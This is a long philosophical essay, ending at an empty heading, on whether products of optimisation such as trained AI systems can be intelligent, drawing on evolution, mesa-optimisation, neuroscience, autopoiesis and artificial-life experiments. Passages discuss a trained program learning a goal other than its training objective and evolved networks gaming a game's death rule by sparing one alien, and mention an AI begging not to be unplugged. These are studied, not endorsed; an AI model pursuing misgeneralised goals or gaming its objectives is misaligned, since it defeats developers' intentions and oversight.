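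The weaker statement is enough to challenge the objection from origin. Natural selection is a blind process that repeatedly keeps whatever does better, so a critic who says that intelligence cannot come from such a process must explain why animals are an exception. The reply does not answer critics who object to calculation or to narrowness.

A critic could avoid the inconsistency by saying that only a fixed objective that someone has written down rules out intelligence. Natural selection has no such objective, so the objection would not apply to animals. But suppose a breeder scored crows on a fixed set of puzzles and bred only from those with the highest scores. If, after a thousand generations, her crows solved unfamiliar problems exactly as well as some wild crows, and by the same brain processes, the critic would have to call the wild crows intelligent and deny that hers were, because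 hers had been selected using a fixed, written objective.

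## Human beings as products of selection and learning

With people in place of the breeder's crows, the parity reply becomes a short argument:

1. If being a product of optimisation rules out intelligence, then human beings are not intelligent.
2. Human beings are intelligent.
3. So being a product of optimisation does not rule out intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise relies on the fact that human beings are products of optimisation, in the weak sense that a blind process kept whatever did better over many generations. A critic who insists that optimisation requires a written objective can reject that premise, but then faces the problem of the breeder's crows.

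The argument requires only that "intelligence" keep the same meaning throughout, even if the word is left undefined, and that people count as intelligent under that meaning. It applies only to the objection from origin.

### How a critic can answer

One answer is to reject the second premise and accept that human beings are not intelligent either. This is consistent, and some philosophers accept a similar conclusion about free will. They hold that nobody has it, because every choice has causes that go back to before the chooser was born. But they have a detailed argument, while the critic has only the principle that optimisation rules out intelligence, which is the point in dispute. We are much surer that Marie Curie was intelligent than of any general principle about optimisation, so if the two conflict, we should give up the principle.

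Accepting the conclusion would also undermine the critic's complaint. The critic said "This language model is not intelligent" to identify something the model lacks. If Curie was not intelligent either, the word "intelligent" no longer identifies it, and we would need another word for what she had and a pocket calculator does not.

A more promising option for the critic is to reject the first premise by naming a real difference between selection and training that matters to intelligence. Brains contain carbon compounds and computer chips contain silicon, but this difference helps the critic only if there is an argument that intelligence depends on the material. A better candidate is that organisms keep themselves alive and trained systems do not, which concerns goals more than origins.

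Critics also point out that trained systems have intelligent designers, while evolution had none. But as with AlphaGo, the designers' work explains where an ability came from and does not show that the system lacks it.

Other proposed differences are not about optimisation. A critic might say, for example, that a language model has never handled a cup. That may be a serious limitation, but engineers could also use optimisation to produce a robot that handles cups, so the complaint concerns what the model can do and what it has learned from.

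The remaining option is to give up the objection from origin and use one of the others. This is not dishonest, since many people who say that a system "just optimises a function" have never separated the different complaints. The parity reply then needs a new argument. To answer the objection from mechanism, it would need the premise that brains only calculate, which does not follow from anything about evolution. It is useless against the objection from narrowness, because people can do many things whatever process produced them. It has some force against the objection from goals, but how much depends on how human desires relate to fitness.

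### Why people do not try to maximise their fitness

In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) call it a "seductive error" to infer that people, deep down, want more descendants because selection favoured traits that led to more descendants. Some mechanisms in the mind do pursue goals. They compare the present state of the world with a state that the brain represents, and change the person's behaviour until the two match. Evolution also involves feedback, because traits affect reproduction and reproduction affects which traits become common. This resemblance leads people to confuse the two processes and suppose that evolution's "goal" is also the organism's.

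Tooby and Cosmides argue that conditions arising after an organism's conception cannot have affected the selection of its genes, which reflect what helped its ancestors to reproduce. When an organism's behaviour increases its fitness today, this is because past selection produced a suitable mechanism and the present still resembles the past in the ways that matter to that mechanism. Evolutionary psychologists therefore describe people as adaptation-executers, meaning that people act on the mechanisms they inherited, whether or not doing so still leads to reproduction.

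In 1988 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social systems within a species could follow from a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity. Tooby and Cosmides accept that such a rule can be useful for building models, just as it can be useful for physicists to say that a particle "wants" to decay. They object only when people take the rule as a literal description of the organism.

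Contraception is the standard example. In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that human brains do not check whether sex could lead to children before producing pleasure. He explains this by how rewards evolved. An animal cannot foresee that eating fatty food in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but it does not need to if fatty food tastes good. The pleasure comes soon enough after eating for the animal to learn from it, and over many generations the animals that felt it left more descendants. When human ancestors became able to plan far ahead, they used this ability to pursue the rewards they had already evolved. A condom lets people have the pleasure of sex without conceiving.

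Yudkowsky thinks a being that cared only about its inclusive fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving people leave no children. But it would need detailed knowledge of what leads to reproduction, and nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Selection also modifies existing brains a little at a time, so it was much easier to add planning to the old rewards than to replace them. His history of these rewards is an undocumented sketch, but the behaviour he wants to explain is familiar.

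It is harder to say how far people in rich countries fall short of maximising their fitness. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in these countries fall short, because birth rates are low and many people have no children. One explanation, which *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls "adaptive lag", is that modern contraception has separated sex from reproduction, and that selection never shaped people to choose the best family size. But *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers think small families may be adaptive under certain conditions, because parents can invest more in each child.

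This second explanation requires parents with fewer children to end up with more grandchildren. If a couple has six children who each have one child, a couple with two children will have more grandchildren only if those two have more than three children each, on average. Using contraception isn't proof of reduced fitness, since it may help parents to raise fewer children who do better. The clearest case of reduced fitness is a couple who decide to have no children and whose decision doesn't help their relatives to have more. They may have thought about it carefully for years and carried out their plan without a mistake, but they have still lowered their fitness.

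The quantity that shaped a thing is not automatically its goal. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but a couple using contraception is not trying to have children. Chalmers and Alexander relied on the same difference between what shaped a mind and what the mind does when they compared language models with people. This difference also weakens the objection from goals, because the objective function engineers used in training need not be the system's goal.

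### Optimisers and what they produce

Hubinger and colleagues make the distinction more precise by defining an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function represented inside the system. Whether something is an optimiser depends on how it works internally, so one cannot tell from its results alone.

Hubinger and colleagues use plants as an example of organisms that are products of optimisation but not optimisers. A seedling that grows towards a window gets more light, and selection favoured plants that did this. The stem bends because a growth hormone collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there lengthen. The seedling does not consider several directions and choose the best. People have many simple responses like this, but they can also compare plans and choose between them. Hubinger and colleagues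 argue that this is why people can do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers.

Being a product of optimisation and being an optimiser can therefore occur separately or together:

| | Product of optimisation | Searches among options |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted line y = 1.75x | Yes, by gradient descent | No |
| A seedling | Yes, by selection | No |
| Deep Blue | Hardly, since experts wrote most of its rules | Yes, among chess moves |
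| AlphaGo during a match | Yes, by training | Yes, among Go moves |
| A person planning a journey | Yes, by selection | Yes, among routes |

A critic who says that a system "merely optimises" could mean that the system was produced by optimisation or that it carries out optimisation itself. In the first sense, people are in the same position as the system, because selection and learning shaped them too. The second sense doesn't count against a system's intelligence, just as working out the shortest way home doesn't count against a driver's.

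Natural selection doesn't fit the definition very well because it has no written objective, but the contrast between seedlings and planners requires only that selection shaped both.

Hubinger and colleagues also give an artificial example of how a goal can differ from the objective function. Suppose engineers train a program to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for red things would earn the same reward. The difference would show only in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The engineers therefore can't tell from the reward function or a perfect training score which program they have produced. They may have produced neither, if the program has learned a set of fixed turns and responses and does no planning.

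### Zador on innate structure and the size of the genome

The comparison so far has been between training and evolution. But people also learn, and their learning looks more like the training of a neural network, in which experience changes the strengths of connections.

In *A critique of pure learning* (Zador 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that training a network corresponds to both evolution and learning in animals. In machine learning, "learning" refers to everything that turns a network with random parameters into one that works. Animals start with much more already in place. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and when a mother of one species raises pups of the other, the pups still dig like their biological parents. Evolution has already given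 animals much of what a network has to get from training. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for the usual kind of training as "supervised learning".

Evolution cannot have set each connection in the human brain, however, because the genome is too small. It has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, which is at least 10¹⁴ connections. To specify where one connection leads, one has to pick out one neuron in 10¹¹, and this takes

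log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.

A full list of the human brain's connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A complete list for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, would fit easily. The human genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size, although the grid would not do anything interesting.

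Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested processes of optimisation. Evolution, the outer process, changes the rules for wiring the brain from generation to generation, and learning, the inner process, changes the connections between neurons within a single life. Animals need both because some features of their environment stay the same for many generations and others do not. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees near its home are.

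A later experiment tested whether compact rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a network with about 600,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. They generated those parameters with a second network of about 2,000 parameters, which they trained to act as a genome. It received the labels of two neurons in the large network and returned the strength of the connection between them.

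The researchers trained the large network on digits for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle. By the end, the small network could generate a large one that recognised 94% of new digits correctly before any further training. A network with random connections got about 10%, and a fully trained one about 98%.

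The inherited structure was quite specialised. It gave no advantage, and slightly slowed learning, when Shuvaev and colleagues retrained the network to recognise items of clothing. They used gradient descent for both the inner and the outer process, so the experiment is not a realistic model of evolution. But it does show that a small set of rules can be enough to produce considerable inborn ability.

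The experiment also raises a problem for the view that training in particular rules out intelligence. The final large network recognises digits without any training of its own, because all the optimisation took place earlier, on other networks. If critics say this network was never trained, their objection does not apply to it, even though it recognises digits in much the same way as a trained network does. If they count the earlier optimisation, they must also count the selection that produced human abilities.

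### Pope's case against the evolutionary comparison

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution is a bad guide to training. He is responding to forecasters who expect AI systems to suddenly become much more capable because humans did, and to people who cite contraception as a warning that AI systems will not pursue the goals their developers intend. He was not writing about whether trained systems are intelligent.

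Pope's main point is that a person's learning takes far more steps than evolution does in the same time. He assumes conservatively that a brain changes its connections twice per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion steps of learning per person for each step of evolution. In most animals, death then destroys nearly everything the individual learned, leaving only a slight change in the species' genes. Humans avoid some of this loss by teaching their children. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, Pope calculates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does.

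Developers of AI systems generally avoid this waste by doing one long training run, in which every step changes the parameters of the model they intend to use. Pope concludes that a person's learning is a much more informative comparison for training than the evolution of the species.

Pope also rejects the usual lesson from contraception, that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and began to behave differently once they entered the modern world. He replies that nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. People learn throughout their lives, from rewards and from errors in their sensory predictions, and people today grow up among supermarkets and pharmacies. A modern person and a prehistoric one are more like two separately trained systems than like one system in two environments.

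Pope's account and that of Tooby and Cosmides are mostly about different things. Tooby and Cosmides emphasise that the mechanisms people have are old, and they are right that the present environment does not explain why people enjoy sugar, since that tendency is inherited. Pope is right that people learn from their present environment which shop sells the best cakes. On either account, the person buying the cake is not trying to maximise fitness.

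His argument leaves the parity reply intact, because the reply does not require evolution and training to take similar numbers of steps or lose information in the same way. These differences would matter if someone used evolution to predict what a training run will produce.

A critic could still object that selection produced only a brain able to learn, and that an adult's intelligence comes from learning, which is not optimisation. People have been writing for only about five thousand years, so selection cannot have built a special ability to read, and the same is true of algebra. To answer this objection, a defender of the parity reply has to look at what learning does in the brain.

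### Direct fit

In *Direct-fit to nature*, the neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that biological and artificial neural networks belong to the same family. Both have an enormous number of adjustable connections. The human brain has more than 100 trillion, with about 300 million in each cubic millimetre of cortex. Both kinds of network adjust their connections over a great many examples until they meet some objective, without first working out the rules behind the examples. Hasson and his colleagues call this direct fit.

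Their argument depends on the difference between interpolation, which is predicting cases that lie among those already met, and extrapolation, which is predicting cases outside them. In a demonstration, they trained a network with about 180,600 parameters on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. For new points within that range, the network predicted as accurately as the correct formula. When they tested it on values from −15 to 15, it failed outside the training range because it had learned the shape of one stretch of the curve and not the formula that produces it.

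They then replaced the sine wave with an irregular curve that followed no simple formula, and trained the network on 30,000 points from the whole range. It predicted new points accurately. Hasson and colleagues think the everyday world is often more like the irregular curve, and that people meet so many examples of most things that they seldom need to extrapolate.

Face recognition is one of Hasson and colleagues' main cases. Google's FaceNet, a face-recognition network, learned from about 200 million pictures of 8 million people, and it identified people it had never been trained on with 95% to 99% accuracy on common tests. People know only about 5,000 faces. They also tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they rarely see, and a network trained only on Western faces has the same trouble with East Asian ones. Hasson and colleagues see people as experts only on the faces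 they have met, and predict that FaceNet would perform more like a person if its developers trained it on about 5,000 faces.

The paper compares direct fit with evolution, matching variation among offspring to the variety of examples a learner meets, and natural selection to the objective function. Evolution fitted fish to water without any understanding of hydrodynamics. A species that leaves its usual surroundings may die out, much as the network failed outside its training range.

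If this account of human learning is correct, the critic cannot separate adult intelligence from optimisation, because optimisation produced both the inherited brain and what the person learned with it. But the evidence for this account is indirect. An artificial network can recognise faces by direct fit, but this does not show that people do it that way. It is better evidence that people and networks both have difficulty with unfamiliar groups of faces, because they then share errors as well as successes, but other theories of learning could also explain this.

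The paper also leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. Hasson and colleagues apply direct fit mainly to what psychologists call System 1, the quick, automatic processes behind seeing, speaking and recognising. They accept that people can also look for general rules and use them in quite new situations, and they assign these abilities to the slower System 2. The model that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law is a good example of direct fit, whereas Newton found the law itself. A critic could therefore say that only the abilities beyond direct fit count as intelligence.

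Their answer is that System 2 has to develop from the same brain, because there is nothing else it could develop from. This is plausible, but it only shows that direct fit provides the material, not how anyone gets from there to a law of gravitation. They also say that nobody knows how far System 2 goes beyond System 1, and that artificial networks kept taking over tasks psychologists had assigned to System 2. Their list of things networks could not do is from 2020 and is no longer a reliable guide. The objection is now about how far a system can generalise.

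Hasson and colleagues disagree with Zador about how much learners need to inherit. Zador thinks learners depend heavily on inborn structure. Hasson's group sees little need for inborn knowledge of subjects such as grammar or number, since a child hears several million words a year and can pick up the patterns. But they also say evolution prepared some of the brain's circuits, so the two sides disagree about how much evolution and learning each contribute. Neither proposes a source of human ability other than these two.

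### The evidence for predictive coding

Alexander's comparison between people and language models relied on the theory of predictive coding, which is more specific than direct fit. Hasson and colleagues mention that predictive coding had gained support over two decades and become central to several theories of the brain.

In a 1999 paper, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a model of vision in which each level of the brain sends a prediction to the level below, and the lower level sends back only the difference between the prediction and what arrived. Learning changes the connections to reduce these errors. After training on natural images, some of the model's units behaved like cells in the visual cortex that respond strongly to a short line and weakly to a longer one. In the model, this happens because lines in natural scenes usually continue, so a long line is easier to predict.

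There is good evidence that the brain makes predictions of some kind. When a person hears a repeated tone and then a different one, for example, scalp electrodes record a distinctive response to the different tone. It is less clear that the brain contains the arrangement Rao and Ballard described. Neurons also respond less to a repeated stimulus simply because they have just been active, which can look much like a successful prediction. The claim that all learning consists of reducing prediction errors is stronger still, and no experiment of this sort could establish it. Pope, for example, lists rewards alongside prediction errors as things people learn from.

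Alexander's claim that people are next-input predictors in the same sense that language models are next-token predictors is therefore a hypothesis with some support. The parity reply does not depend on whether it is true, because selection shaped the brain regardless of how the brain learns.

### "Intelligent" does not mean "optimising"

A critic can accept all of this and still object that "intelligent" never meant good at optimising. Evolution produced eyes, wings and immune systems, yet few people would call it intelligent, since it understands nothing and cannot consider a design before trying it. If a process can optimise this successfully without intelligence, then the fact that a system optimises, or was produced by optimisation, is no reason to call it intelligent.

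Someone who defines intelligence by success might reply that evolution is intelligent in a slow and wasteful way. The word can be used that way, but the parity reply is then unnecessary, because such a definition ignores how a system came about.

On any other definition, the critic's point is correct, and it limits the parity reply, which defeats an argument against the intelligence of trained systems but does not show that they are intelligent. A pupil who proves that she did not copy has not shown that her answers are right. Likewise, a trained system may still be as unintelligent as the fitted line even if its origin does not disqualify it.

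The human case shows that a blind process of optimisation can produce something intelligent, and Hubinger and colleagues call it, to some extent, an existence proof. But the same process also produced ferns, tapeworms and mosses, and far more organisms like these than intelligent ones, so having such an origin doesn't count in favour of something being intelligent.

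## A bacterium, a digital organism and the question of having goals of one's own

The critic's best answer to the parity reply is that only organisms pursue goals of their own, even if optimisation produced both organisms and AI systems.

An early version of the objection appeared in Time magazine in May 1997, during Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, agreed that no human could beat the world champion even once without considerable intelligence. But he denied that Deep Blue had a mind, because it "wants nothing, fears nothing, enjoys nothing, needs nothing and cares about nothing". He said it played chess because people had designed it to, just as they design toasters to toast. He also compared it with a calculator. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but since calculators can do it too, he concluded that arithmetic does not require a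 mind.

Gelernter's conclusion was about minds, and he did not expect better performance to change it. He thought computers might one day be better than humans at nearly everything and still have no mind at all. On his own account, then, a machine that wants nothing could outdo people at almost any task. To reach a conclusion about intelligence, the critic needs a further premise:

1. Nothing is intelligent unless it has goals of its own.
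2. A trained system has no goals of its own.
3. So no trained system is intelligent.

Both premises depend on what makes a goal a system's own. Many defenders of the second premise think even bacteria have such goals, so they can't require a system to think about its goals or choose them deliberately.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*Escherichia coli* is a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims with several thin filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second, which biologists call a run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, turning on the spot for about a tenth of a second. The next run goes off in a largely random direction.

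The cell changes how often it tumbles because it cannot steer towards food. Receptors on its surface bind certain molecules, such as the amino acid aspartate. Empty receptors promote a chemical signal that makes the motors reverse and the cell tumble. When more aspartate binds, the signal weakens and the cell runs for longer before tumbling. Slower chemical changes then reset the receptors within seconds, so a steady concentration soon stops having any effect. The cell therefore responds to whether the concentration has recently risen.

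A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, and after each tumble it is equally likely to head up or down the concentration gradient. Runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds on average, runs down it last 1 second, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. One run of each kind takes the cell 30 micrometres up and 20 down, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.7 seconds. In a minute it gains about 220 micrometres, or 110 times its own length, even though half its runs go down the gradient.

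Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, treat this as a very simple form of anticipation. For the bacterium's ancestors, a rising concentration usually meant more food ahead, so the cell's response suits something that has not happened yet. They stress that the bacterium intends nothing and is not aware of what it is doing. The response can fail, because the top of a sugar gradient does not always have plenty of food. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* is attracted even to some chemicals it can hardly use as food. Like people who use contraception, the bacterium acts on an inherited mechanism whether or not the result increases its fitness.

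A small wheeled robot with a light sensor could follow the same rule, driving straight while the light gets brighter and turning at random when it gets dimmer. It would find a lamp much as the bacterium finds sugar. If the bacterium has a goal of its own and the robot does not, the rule they share cannot explain the difference.

### Cells that make their own parts

Many philosophers and biologists think the difference is that the bacterium uses the sugar to build and repair its enzymes, membrane, receptors and motors, including the ones that brought it to the sugar. The robot's parts came from a factory, and finding the lamp does nothing to maintain them. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named an organism's continuous production of itself *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self" and "making".

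*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes three processes in a cell that depend on one another. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. Those molecules fold and fit together properly only in the right chemical conditions inside the cell. The membrane and its transport proteins maintain these conditions by controlling what enters and leaves, and are assembled from molecules that metabolism makes. In this arrangement, which biologists call organisational closure, each process depends on at least one other process in the system and helps to produce at least one other. The cell is still open to its surroundings, since it needs food and has to get rid of waste.

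A candle flame also lasts only as long as it takes in fuel and oxygen, and its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does not make the wax or the wick. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If that were enough to make something an agent, the word "agent" would no longer distinguish norms that a system generates from functions that a user or observer assigns to it.

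According to Jaeger, self-production gives an organism a goal that nobody had to set, which is to stay alive. Swimming towards sugar is good for the bacterium because sugar keeps the cell's processes going, and swimming towards poison is bad because poison can end them. The setting on a thermostat, by contrast, is good or bad only for the people in the room. Jaeger argues that algorithms likewise always act on behalf of someone else, even when their designers specify the task very indirectly. He and his colleagues add that a system has no reason to act if it cannot perish or be damaged.

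*E. coli* also meets a widely used definition of agency. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies three conditions from earlier work. An agent must maintain its own separate identity, have norms by which its activity can succeed or fail, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings rather than just undergo them. The paper cites a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient as a standard example that meets all three.

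However, organisms do not always act to stay alive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Jaeger explains most cases of self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, which here means that the bee's relatives benefit. This explains well why bees sting, but it relies on selection among the bee's ancestors, and stinging does nothing to keep the bee's own processes going.

Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) avoids this difficulty by including selection from the start. He argues that selection has given organisms internal mechanisms that substitute for selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of its taste, before any poison can kill it. AI systems, on his account, are "allotelic", meaning that their goals serve others. If the electricity fails, a language model stops and does nothing to restore the supply, which is left to the data centre's staff. Heylighen says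 that such systems have acquired preferences through training but have no inherent values.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further and claims that no purely computational process could ever produce itself or have norms of its own, because computation is "observer-assigned", meaning that a physical process counts as computing something only because an observer interprets its states that way. Even if this is true, a running program is also a physical process, and the currents in the chip flow however anyone interprets them. Today's chips do not build and repair themselves, but that is due to how people make computers and does not show that a machine that computes could never produce its own parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson are more careful, and say that purpose from within is not enough on its own to separate every organism from every possible machine.

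### The Avida experiment

Digital organisms, which are computer programs, are a good test of these ideas because they copy themselves, mutate and compete as bacteria do, but do not build the machinery that runs them. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a software platform for studying the evolution of these programs, to investigate how a complex ability can evolve.

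Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions were enough for the program to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. The original program produced an average of about 0.225 mutations each time it copied itself. Each new copy replaced a neighbouring program or its own parent, so programs that copied themselves faster tended to become more common.

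A program in Avida needed "energy", meaning processing time, to run its instructions. It received some according to its length and could get more by performing any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings and gives 1 wherever they match and 0 elsewhere. For example, 1100 and 1010 match in the first and last places, so the result is 1001. The only logic instruction available gives 0 where both strings have a 1, and 1 everywhere else, so the same two strings give 0111. A program has to use this instruction at least five times, and combine the results correctly, to perform EQU.

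The simplest functions doubled a program's energy, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards were multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions would get energy about 34 million (2²⁵) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

Lenski and colleagues also ran ten populations under each of the 36 possible arrangements in which one or two of the eight simpler functions went unrewarded.

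| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but it never evolved when none of them was rewarded. This was true even though the populations without these rewards tested more programs, on average about 21.5 million different ones, compared with 12.2 million in the first group. Without the rewards, selection did not preserve the pieces from which a program could build EQU.

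Fitness sometimes fell on the way to EQU. In one population that the researchers examined closely, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's fitness. The next mutation in that line of descent produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU, so EQU depended on that mutation.

Lenski and colleagues considered the criticism that they had "stacked the deck" by making the simpler functions useful. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, which is a good defence of the experiment as a test of that theory. But a critic of AI can still point out that the researchers decided what was useful, since EQU gave a program energy because of a table of rewards they had written, whereas sugar gives a bacterium energy because of its chemistry.

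### Self-replication without a reward

In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) evolved small neural networks without scoring their performance. They placed the networks in a row of cells and gave each one a simulated control task. At every step, a network had some chance of producing a slightly altered copy in a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. A network disappeared if it met the condition that the researchers had defined as death.

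In one task, the network had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it died if the pole fell. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never let the pole fall, and its copies soon filled all 32 cells.

The results in video games were stranger. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, the network died if it missed the ball. The population eventually found a position where its paddle could stay still while the computer opponent returned the ball to the same place for ever. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots descending aliens, the game and the network's life both ended when the last alien died. The surviving networks shot every alien except one and then dodged its attacks. Nobody had asked for this strategy, and the original game rewards players for killing all the aliens.

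Although there was no reward, the rule for death had much the same effect. Suppose a network has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to copy itself at each step. One that lasts 100 steps will make one attempt on average, and one that lasts 1,500 steps will make fifteen. The standard version of the pole-balancing task gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so it ranks these two networks in the same order. Schmidgall and Hays removed the explicit score, but they still decided which behaviour would spread.

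The surviving Space Invaders networks show that a system's behaviour can differ from what anyone intended. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that we should expect this of complex artefacts, because nothing in an artefact limits it to its maker's intentions, and nobody can foresee how all its parts will interact with its surroundings. If "goals" means patterns of behaviour that regularly lead to some result, this counts against Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. But behaviour can be unintended without being a goal of the system's own, as when a door squeaks.

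### What these programs lack

The experiments separate several features that occur together in a bacterium.

| | *E. coli* | Avida program | Self-replicating network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | Yes | Yes | No, other software copies it | No |
| Behaviour affects how many copies follow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through what people decide |
| Adjusts to changing surroundings | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes, within a conversation |
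| Makes the machinery that runs it | Yes | No | No | No |

The last row matters most to defenders of autopoiesis. A bacterium's genes contain the instructions for the enzymes that read those genes, and the cell has to keep replacing these enzymes. An Avida program copies its list of instructions, but the software supplies the virtual processor that carries them out. Jaeger draws the same contrast between cells and computers, arguing that in a cell, reading the genetic "tape" produces the parts of the machine that reads it.

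A second difference is that an active bacterium has to repair damage all the time, while an Avida program does not decay if it does nothing. Someone can switch off Avida overnight and restart it in the morning without harming the programs, and laboratories can freeze-dry bacteria and revive them years later, so surviving a pause does not show that a thing has no goals.

Suppose programmers changed Avida so that each program had to build its own virtual processor from scarce parts and repair it as it wore out. Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-production, and mentions simulations in which patterns produce themselves and programs whose operations can change their own rules. But he thinks such an imitation would very probably not be alive because, in his view, no algorithm can capture everything a living system could do, and the design of computers isolates software from the physical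 world.

Even if the imitation is incomplete, it could still have goals, just as a mouse has goals although it cannot do everything a human being can. Its isolation is a more serious reason to doubt that it has them, because the virtual processor would need no real materials and people would still have to maintain the physical computer. Some properties survive simulation, such as a calculator's ability to add, and others do not, such as a storm's ability to make people wet. Defenders of autopoiesis have to show that having goals is a property of the second kind.

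The critic can defend the second premise for existing systems without winning that argument, though the first premise is harder to defend. If a goal is a system's own only when the system produces and maintains itself, then neither the programs in these experiments nor today's language models have goals of their own.

### Whether intelligence requires such goals

Jaeger builds the first premise into his definition of general intelligence, whose requirements include reasoning, solving problems, learning and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". A system without goals of its own therefore lacks general intelligence by his definition. But this does not show that it reasons or learns any worse, or that it has no intelligence of any kind. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, it does not matter who chose the goals.

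We often recognise intelligence in people who are working towards goals that others have set. A court interpreter shows intelligence in finding the right words, although she does not choose what the witness says and may not care who wins. The critic can reply that she still has goals of her own, such as earning a living.

Some neurological patients come closer to the case the critic needs. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three people who, after brain damage, did almost nothing on their own initiative. They became active when other people prompted them, and their intellectual capacities were normal. These cases show that a person can lose most of the ability to start pursuing goals without a similar loss of intelligence. They do not prove that a being that never had goals could be intelligent, because the patients had living bodies and had wanted things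 all their lives before the damage.

Having goals of one's own is not enough for intelligence. Bacteria have such goals, if defenders of autopoiesis are right, and *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* attributes agendas even to the parts of organisms. The critic claims only that such goals are necessary for intelligence, but we can still ask what they contribute to it.

Jaeger and colleagues answer that any real situation has indefinitely many features, and that an organism has to work out which ones matter before it can reason about them. They call this relevance realization. If someone goes to collect a parcel, for example, it matters that the post office closes at five and requires identification, but not what colour the door is. Which features matter depends on what one is trying to do. They infer that a system that wants nothing cannot find anything relevant, and that algorithms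 work only on problems that someone has already defined.

This is the best argument for the first premise, because picking out what matters is part of intelligence. But it shows only that relevance depends on some goal. The closing time matters just as much if the parcel belongs to a friend. A system given the friend's goal could in principle work out what matters for achieving it, and researchers can test how well it does this. Heylighen agrees with Jaeger that AI systems have no goals of their own, yet he credits language models with "remarkable intelligence". He thinks they have absorbed human values from human texts, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant. If he is right, a system can use borrowed goals to pick out what is relevant, and doesn't need its own as Jaeger and colleagues thought.

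Other writers use the same facts about living things to reach conclusions about consciousness. Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, argue that organisms have "skin in the game" because they must maintain themselves, and suggest that consciousness may depend on such biological organisation. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, regard autopoietic life as a necessary sign of a conscious subject and conclude that it is permissible to unplug an AI system that begs to stay on. These arguments may matter a great deal for how people should treat such systems, but they concern consciousness and do not show that a system lacks intelligence.

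One reply is that goals of one's own matter for agency or welfare but not for intelligence. This directly contradicts the first premise, so it does not change the subject. A defender of trained systems would change the subject by arguing that these systems might have feelings after all. That argument would answer Gelernter's complaint about minds but leave open whether intelligence requires feelings.

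### Drives that nobody chose

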